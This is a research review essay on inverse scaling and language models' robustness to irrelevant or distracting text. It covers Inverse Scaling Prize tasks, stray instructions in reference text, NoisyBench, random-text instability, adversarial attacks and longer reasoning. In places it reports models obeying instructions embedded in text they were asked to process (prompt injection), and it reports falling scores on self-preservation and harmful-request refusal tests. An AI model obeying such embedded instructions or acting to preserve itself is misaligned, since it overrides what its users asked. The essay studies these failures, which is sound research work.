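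A task can therefore be "U-shaped" and still be a problem for the largest model. The largest model does worse than the smallest on eight of the eleven tasks, counting Prompt Injection as the eleventh. McKenzie and colleagues make this objection about Memo Trap, Resisting Correction and NeQA, and it applies equally to Modus Tollens.

The label "inverse" is also imprecise, because Redefine is the only task on which PaLM gets worse with every increase in size. In Prompt Injection, a model must repeat or capitalise text that contains an instruction. The task is scored by loss, so lower is better. PaLM's loss rises from 0.3 to 2.2 as the model grows to 62 billion parameters, then falls to 1.7 at a larger size.

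The left side of each U also depends on a single model, PaLM 1B, which was trained on only 40 billion tokens, while the others were trained on 780 billion. Without it, Hindsight Neglect, Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens would show steady improvement instead of a U. Its perfect score on Modus Tollens is also misleading, because the right answer to every question in that dataset is "Yes", so a model can get 100% by always saying yes.

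OpenAI's GPT-4 also had mixed results. McKenzie and colleagues report that it had near-perfect accuracy on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, but did worse than guessing and worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

A trend can also reverse for the worse. In most of the contest's model families with small enough models, performance on Prompt Injection improved and then declined beyond about $10^{21}$ training operations. Small models couldn't do the task. Mid-sized models repeated the text as asked, and larger ones started to follow the instruction inside it.

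### The distractor-task explanation

Wei and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains a true task and an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither and perform at about chance. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, so they score below chance. Large models can do the true task, so performance recovers. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

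In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on NeQA, which they had submitted to the contest. A typical question is "A beagle is not a type of", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". They separately measured how well models answered the original questions, without "not", and how well models told original questions from negated ones. The first skill improved roughly steadily with size, while the second stayed low and then rose sharply.

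A formula shows how two improving skills can produce a falling score. Let $a$ be the probability that a model can answer the original question, and $h$ the probability that it takes account of the "not". If it ignores the "not", knowing the original answer leads it to the wrong option. With two options, its accuracy is

$$P = h\,a + (1 - h)(1 - a)$$

A small model with $a = 0.55$ and $h = 0.05$ gets about 46% right. A medium-sized one with $a = 0.8$ and $h = 0.1$ gets 26%, and a large one with $a = 0.95$ and $h = 0.9$ gets 86%. As long as $h$ is below one half, any improvement in $a$ lowers the score, so knowing more about beagles can make the score fall without any separate failure growing.

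The model size at which performance began to improve also depended on the prompt. GPT-3 models got worse with size on plain questions. With a hint, they got worse and then better, and with worked examples that included reasoning, they improved with size. However, Zhang and colleagues chose their 100 test questions from those whose original versions larger models clearly answered better, so the results probably overstate the decline on negated questions in general.

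Prompting had large but uneven effects on PaLM as well. One worked example, chosen at random for each question, raised the 540B model's accuracy on Pattern Match Suppression from 0.1% to 24.4%, but using the same handwritten example for every question gave only 0.2%. Adding written-out reasoning to that handwritten example raised accuracy to 52.2%, but on Sig Figs, adding reasoning cut accuracy from 72.8% to 32.5%.

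One can name a plausible distractor task for almost any failure after seeing it, which weakens the explanation. Without measurements like those for NeQA, the explanation doesn't predict how large a model must be to recover, or whether it ever will. McKenzie and colleagues find recovery plausible for distractor tasks and misleading examples, but harder to predict where memorised text competes with the prompt.

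There is even less reason to expect a reversal for random words. After "Calculator. The capital of Germany is", a model could in principle learn that "Calculator" is unlikely to come next, but training gives it little incentive to do so. In the Llama-3.1-8B prompts about capital cities, the random word had a probability of about 0.2%. Redistributing that probability over the other tokens would reduce the training loss at that position by only about 0.002, whereas a right answer at 74% still leaves a loss of 0.3. A failure that rarely adds much to the training loss could persist in much larger models.

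### Inverse scaling in newer models

Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on a minority of tests. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares released models that process both images and text and finds the larger model ahead in 74.8% of comparisons. The exceptions cluster in visual perception, spatial reasoning across several images and some science subjects. Asking the models to reason step by step corrected fewer than half of the individual errors, and inverse scaling remained in a quarter of the cases where it had appeared. Some of the apparent improvement came from the smaller model getting worse.

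*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters average 66.1% and larger ones 41.5%. Such problems make up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. They were chosen because large models do badly on them, and some of those low scores are due to chance, so the gap would probably be smaller in a repeat test.

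A reversal can also depend on the set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared two set-ups for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. As models improved, accuracy changed direction in one set-up and rose smoothly in the other.

### Stray instructions in reference text

People often ask a model to process text that contains instructions meant for somebody else. An incident report might include a colleague's request for a numbered list in next week's slides. If the user asks only for the names and dates in the report, the model should ignore the colleague's request.

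Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, DistractionIF, in *The Curse of Helpfulness*. Each item has one main task, such as translation or summarising, and a reference text containing three stray instructions written as ordinary notes and comments. They presented the items in three ways: with the task and text in one message, with the text first and the task in a later message, and with the task in the system prompt, which developers use to set a model's general instructions.

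An answer passes only if it does the main task, follows none of the three stray instructions and keeps the right format. Su and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers and checked 200 of its judgements for each model in a representative set.

In the Qwen3 family, without explicit reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 65.97% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. Passing requires meeting all five criteria, which magnifies the difference. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, these pass rates would correspond to the smaller model meeting each one 92% of the time and the larger model 82%.

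Following a stray instruction depends on the instruction's meaning, so it isn't mechanical copying. Copying from a note with an instruction to write a numbered list would make the words "numbered" and "list" more likely. A model that follows the instruction produces the numbers and layout of a list, which the note doesn't contain.

Copying and following instructions can conflict. When the task is to repeat a text, copying a stray instruction word for word is correct and carrying it out is wrong. The Qwen3 result therefore can't confirm that copying strengthens with size. It is closer to the NeQA case, in which the model gets the wrong result by applying a useful skill in the wrong place.

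A small model may also pass because it can't recognise a comment as a request or can't carry the request out. It then gets the same credit as a model that recognised the request and ignored it, which may partly explain the 0.6B model's high score.

The evidence for a size trend comes only from Qwen3. Su and colleagues also tested DeepSeek, Kimi, GPT and Gemini models, but not a range of sizes from any of them. They report that the leading proprietary models generally did better, though none resisted every distraction. More capable models are evidently not always more prone to this failure. The Gemini result calls for some caution because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the test items and the reference answers.

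Explicit reasoning lowered the scores of the dense Qwen3 models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. It raised the scores of all three Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, which have 30, 80 and 235 billion parameters in total but use only some of them for each token.

Total size can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning helped a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model but not a dense model of about the same size. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture and scale without equally large dense models. The main comparison has the same problem, since the 0.6B model is dense and the 235B model is a mixture of experts.

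Su and colleagues also checked whether the trend appears in perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. They compared 131 bad answers from the 235B model with good answers to the same items. In the 0.6B model, the bad answers had 2.24 times the perplexity of the good ones. The ratio rose to 2.55 in the 1.7B model, then fell to about 1.3 in the 32B model. They conclude that larger models distinguish less sharply between good and bad answers.

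The comparison is confounded, however, because a Qwen3 model wrote all the bad answers and Gemini wrote the good ones. Larger Qwen3 models may assign higher probability to the bad answers just because the style is similar to their own. Including correct answers written by the 235B model would have tested this.

Further training reduced the failure without changing the model's size. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 similar items, with a reward for each criterion an answer met. Its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% with everything in one message, from 63.4% to 66.3% with the task in a later message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% with the task in the system prompt. Scores on two general tests of instruction following also rose slightly, so the improvement didn't come from the model becoming less willing to follow instructions. The perplexity ratio barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.51, which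 is another reason to doubt that it reflects the cause of the failure.

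## Whether scaling makes models more robust

Whether larger language models are more robust depends partly on what "robust" means. When a prompt contains irrelevant text, a larger model can answer more questions correctly than a smaller one and still lose more accuracy compared with how it does without that text.

### Three meanings of robustness

Suppose researchers give two models the same 100 questions, first alone and then after each of two irrelevant passages, A and B. The table shows invented results.

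| Questions answered correctly | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 60 | 90 |
| After passage A | 55 | 75 |
| After passage B | 55 | 75 |
| After A and also after B | 52 | 50 |

Whether the large model is more robust depends on how robustness is measured. It is more accurate than the small model on disturbed prompts (75 against 55), but it loses more correct answers between clean and disturbed prompts (15 against 5). The small model also has slightly better worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right whichever passage comes first.

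In symbols, let $s(x, c)$ be the probability that a model answers question $x$ correctly after text $c$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for no added text. Then

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{x,c}[s(x,c)] \qquad D = \mathbb{E}_x[s(x,\varnothing)] - A \qquad W = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_c s(x,c)\right]$$

where $A$ is disturbed accuracy, $D$ is the drop and $W$ is worst-case accuracy. Someone choosing a model for a search assistant will care mostly about $A$. The drop shows how much they could gain by cleaning up the prompt, and worst-case accuracy matters most when an attacker chooses the text.

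The drop in accuracy makes weak models look more robust than they are, since a model that guesses every answer has no accuracy above chance to lose. One remedy is to count only the questions that a model got right without the added text. But a stronger model's correct answers include harder questions, which may be easier to disturb. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), a study of questions about public companies, defines a distraction rate as the share of previously correct answers that irrelevant context makes wrong. It reports this rate separately for different levels of baseline accuracy.

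### The argument from opposite trends

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja and colleagues conclude that scaling alone reshapes models' sensitivity to context without resolving it. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Meaningless text in the prompt shifts the scores of larger models more.
2. A larger shift is a failure of robustness.
3. The trend continues above 13 billion parameters and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.
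4. "Scaling" means adding parameters.

In both model families, random words reduce the right answer's margin more as models get larger. This supports the claim that the shift grows too, though there is some reason for doubt because logits have no fixed zero and most of the evidence comes from models trained on the Pile. The evidence is weaker for irrelevant sentences.

The claim that a larger shift is a failure is harder to defend. The right answer's final margin over the random word is higher in the largest models, so they are less likely to answer "Calculator" despite the larger shift. Longer prompts, which can contain thousands of stray words, could make copying more harmful without making the larger model worse than the smaller one. After a random word, the odds of that word against the right answer are about 1 to 3,800 in the 13B Cerebras-GPT model and 1 to 255 in the 111M model. If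 1,000 different words each had those odds, together they would be about a quarter as probable as the right answer in the 13B model and almost four times as probable in the 111M model.

How much a model copies from irrelevant text may also be a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues looked for attention heads that give the right answer less support when irrelevant text comes first. These heads promoted words from the irrelevant text, but most of the lost support came from the question itself contributing less. None of the 20 highest-scoring heads was among the entrainment heads used for comparison. A distractor's logit shift could therefore grow with model size while the harm to the right answer followed a different trend.

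The premise about larger and post-trained models has the least support. The two model families only go up to 12 and 13 billion parameters, and the Cerebras-GPT curve is nearly flat after 2.7 billion. In the premise's favour, a random word reduces the right answer's margin about as much in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as in the base model. That comparison covers only one model size, so it doesn't show a trend.

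Finally, one could object that the argument refutes a claim few people make, since developers rarely add parameters without changing anything else. This narrow sense of "scaling" still matters to anyone choosing between sizes of a single model family, but it is much less useful for predicting whether next year's models will be more robust than this year's.

The conclusion that size doesn't guarantee robustness can hold even if some of the four premises fail. It only requires tasks on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, such as ignoring stray instructions in the Qwen3 family. Showing that larger models become less robust in general would take much more evidence, including evidence about their answers.

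### Accuracy with distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, measured accuracy directly. Their test, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 existing benchmarks that cover retrieved documents, reasoning, tool use and alignment (here, social bias and signs of self-preservation). Each question appears alone and with three kinds of distractor:

- Random documents: 100 documents that have nothing to do with the question.
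- Random chats: 20 unrelated conversations between users and chatbots.
- Hard negatives: text that resembles the question's subject but doesn't help to answer it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote the hard negatives, except those for the retrieval benchmarks, which have their own. Lee and colleagues discarded distractors that gave away or changed the right answer. Most of the rest are longer than 12,000 tokens, so they disturb the input far more than one stray word does.

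Among six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally had higher accuracy with distractors present and lost less accuracy because of them. The pattern was similar for all three kinds of distractor. The biggest improvement came between the 4B and 8B models, while the 14B and 32B models performed almost identically.

This doesn't contradict the entrainment results, but it shows that we can't predict a growing loss of accuracy from a growing logit shift.

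Two Google models show how disturbed accuracy and the drop can disagree in practice. The table gives their average NoisyBench scores.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 77.8 | 70.6 |
| Random documents | 70.8 | 65.2 |
| Random chats | 62.5 | 56.9 |
| Hard negatives | 48.0 | 45.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher in every row but loses more points in every condition, for example 29.8 against 25.0 with hard negatives. Google hasn't published the sizes of these models, so the comparison can't show the effect of parameter count.

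The averages exaggerate some of the losses because they are harmonic means (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals), which a single very low score can dominate. The paper's headline drop of up to 80% comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. Much of that fall is due to one tool-use test, where its score went from 10.2 to 0.8. Its arithmetic mean fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. The comparison between the two Gemini models gives the same result with arithmetic means.

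Lee and colleagues also say that random text alone is enough to make models misaligned. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on a test of social bias, but their results table lists that fall under hard negatives. Random documents lowered the score only to 90.0%. The model's result on the self-preservation test supports their claim better, since random chats lowered that score from 84.4% to 53.7%.

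### Stable averages and unstable answers

A model's average accuracy can stay the same while its answers to individual questions change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of invented words made of random letters in front of questions from four benchmarks. The words contained no information about the answers. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied negated questions.)

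For each question $i$, $\Delta_i$ is the change in the probability of a correct answer, averaged over ten such texts. Zhang and colleagues define instability as the average size of this change, ignoring its direction:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

If the invented words raise the probability of a correct answer from 40% to 80% on one question and lower it from 80% to 40% on another, average accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 40 points. They also report the average drop on the 10% of questions with the largest drops. The table shows percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the models' explicit reasoning switched off.

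| Model | Average change | Instability | Loss in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Some instability would appear even if the added text did nothing, because these models sample their answers at random. Zhang and colleagues estimated this instability from repeated answers to the plain questions and subtracted it. For GPT-5.5, the correction removes about half of the raw loss in the worst 10%.

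The remaining effect is mostly real, since each model's changes on individual questions were fairly consistent between two halves of the trials. But the changes did not correlate between models (0.00 on average), so knowing which questions are fragile for one model does little to help predict which are fragile for another.

These figures could still understate the problem because they average over ten texts, so a text that helps on a question can offset one that hurts. The worst 10% are the most affected questions, not the most harmful texts, so worst-case accuracy could be lower than the table suggests.

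Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the invented words have almost no overlap with the questions or answers. The results also show no trend with size. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 have similar accuracy on the plain questions (80.2% and 81.2%), yet GPT-5.4 is about twice as unstable. No one could have predicted that difference from the entrainment curves for base models of up to 13 billion parameters, so newer models need to be tested separately.

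### Deliberate attacks

An attacker searches for input that makes the model fail, rather than picking irrelevant text at random. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran automated attacks on models they had first trained on classification tasks, such as recognising spam. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

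An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the example correctly beforehand. Otherwise, an error could reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of robustness. Simple tasks also made the comparison between sizes fairer, since even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of ordinary messages correctly.

Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. When Pythia models classified film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, larger models were no more robust.

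The results were more consistent after adversarial training, which trains models on attacked examples with the correct labels. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, though they used more computation. They were also more robust to attacks that differed slightly from those in training, but no model was reliably robust to very different ones.

Attackers kept an advantage at every model size. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. That is an extrapolation, but it gives some reason to think that size matters more when training includes the kind of disturbance the model will face.

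A model's resistance to distraction and its resistance to attack also don't always match. Lee and colleagues found that random documents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average refusal rate for disguised harmful requests from 38.1% to 49.0%, but lowered the rate for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 82.3% to 75.9%.

### Training data and post-training

A change in training can make a model much less distractible without changing its size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes a test with four worked examples followed by a factual question. Adding documents that didn't contain the answer reduced scores by 30% to 40%. Training the model on question-and-answer examples with irrelevant context cut that loss to 10%. The training examples closely resembled the test, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of distraction.

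The training method also matters. Lee and colleagues built a training set with distractors and tried three methods on it. The table gives average scores with hard negatives.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 41.6 |
| Imitating example answers | 16.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| Reward for correct answers and for finding the helpful information | 33.4 | 44.4 |

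Training the models to imitate good answers made both worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the loss of earlier skills. Training with rewards helped the smaller model much more than the larger one. The untrained models' scores differ by several points from those in the paper's main results (32.7 and 35.0), so the larger model's 2.8-point gain could be noise.

Post-training has mixed effects. Instruction tuning reduced the average accuracy loss caused by context by 40% to 70% in the three model pairs that Liu and Chu compared. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with meaningless text. On MMLU, post-training raised the instability of Qwen3.5-9B from 3.7 to 6.3 points, while its accuracy on the plain questions barely changed. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the loss in the worst 10% rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points, although that model also became much more accurate and so had more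 accuracy to lose.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, through its training. Instability emerged during pretraining as accuracy improved. It rose again when the model was trained on example conversations, though accuracy changed little. More training can therefore make a model more capable but less stable, even if its size stays the same.

### More reasoning before the answer

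Developers can also scale the computation a model uses to answer each question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways of doing this: extending one chain of reasoning, sampling several complete answers and combining them, and searching through partial answers. These methods fail in different ways, so treating them as one "budget" makes results hard to compare. The experiments with distractors mostly concern longer chains of reasoning.

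In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested these with very easy questions. A typical prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or program code, and then asks how many fruits there are, which is always two.

With numerical distractors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt had five distractors. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it improved when asked to reason more if the distractor was program code.

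The Claude result is stronger evidence than the DeepSeek one because Claude's accuracy fell in both of the set-ups Gema and colleagues used to vary reasoning length. In the first, they requested different amounts of reasoning. In the second, they let each model answer five times and sorted the answers by length. DeepSeek's large decline appeared only in the second.

Sorting can't show that long reasoning causes errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes an alternative explanation, in which an early mistake leads the model to produce a long answer as it tries to recover.

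The same problem affects NoisyBench. Lee and colleagues also sorted five answers by length and found that, with hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark they examined. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. Distractors more similar to the question led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy, so a confusing distractor could cause both.

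More reasoning does help against meaningless text. Zhang and colleagues found that a low level of reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability, though going from medium to high didn't reduce the loss in the worst 10% any further. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step on MMLU-Pro reduced that loss from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

These findings are compatible. Most of the errors that invented words caused in GPT-5.4's MMLU-Pro answers were calculation mistakes, which reasoning can catch. A model can work irrelevant numbers that look useful into its reasoning much more easily than random letters. Gema and colleagues saw models try to use all the information in the prompt, return to the simple answer, and then go back to the distractors.

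Longer reasoning and larger model size also seem to hurt performance on different tasks. Gema and colleagues found little decline with longer reasoning on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks or on the school math problems with irrelevant sentences that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023.

Reasoning is less clearly helpful for simple recall, such as naming a capital city. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more reasoning can reduce performance on questions that depend heavily on knowledge.

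### Whether retrieved text needs more curation

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja and colleagues conclude from the opposite trends that choosing retrieved text carefully becomes more important as models grow. This is true only if the difference in accuracy between carefully and carelessly chosen text increases with model size. They measured logit shifts, not accuracy, so they didn't test whether it does.

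Their own results could even suggest the opposite. A search system selects text that resembles the query, so its mistakes are usually on the right subject. In their experiments, related statements influence larger models less. The influence that grows most with model size comes from isolated random words, which are probably a small part of what a search system returns.

Text on the same subject as the question can also harm performance by far the most. On two NoisyBench tests that require combining facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores changed as follows.

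| | MultiHop-RAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 84.0 | 87.3 |
| Random documents | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Hard negatives | 33.0 | 37.4 |

For this model, removing misleading passages on the right subject (hard negatives) would help much more than removing unrelated ones. This doesn't always hold, since gpt-oss-120b lost only 4.6 points to hard negatives on MultiHop-RAG.

The Qwen3 results also count against the claim that curation becomes more important, since larger models generally lost less to distractors and the two largest lost about the same amount. But those results aren't specific to retrieval, and Qwen3 is only one model family.

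The decision to keep a passage also depends on how much the model gains from useful text. Suppose a passage has probability $p$ of containing evidence the model needs. If it does, including it raises accuracy by $g$ points, and if it doesn't, including it lowers accuracy by $h$. Keeping the passage is worthwhile when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,h \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

With $g = 30$ and $h = 5$, the system should keep any passage with more than a 14% chance of being useful. If a larger model doubled both numbers, the threshold would stay the same, but the loss from each sorting mistake would double. If a larger model only halved the harm, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the system could be less selective.

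Changing the model can also partly replace curation. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues tested four base models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions that came with the right evidence and some irrelevant passages. They stopped about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the passages when producing the answer. This recovered 48.5% of the accuracy lost on HotpotQA, which uses Wikipedia articles, and 63.3% on PubMedQA, which uses medical abstracts. Blocking 20 heads, including some that also read useful evidence, recovered only 29.5% on HotpotQA and 35.9% on PubMedQA.

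The method doesn't identify which passages are relevant, so it can't replace curation entirely. Because the four models are similar in size, the experiment doesn't show whether larger models need curation more. A direct test would give every model in a family the same questions with useful passages, with misleading passages and with no passages, then measure how $g$ and $h$ change with size.
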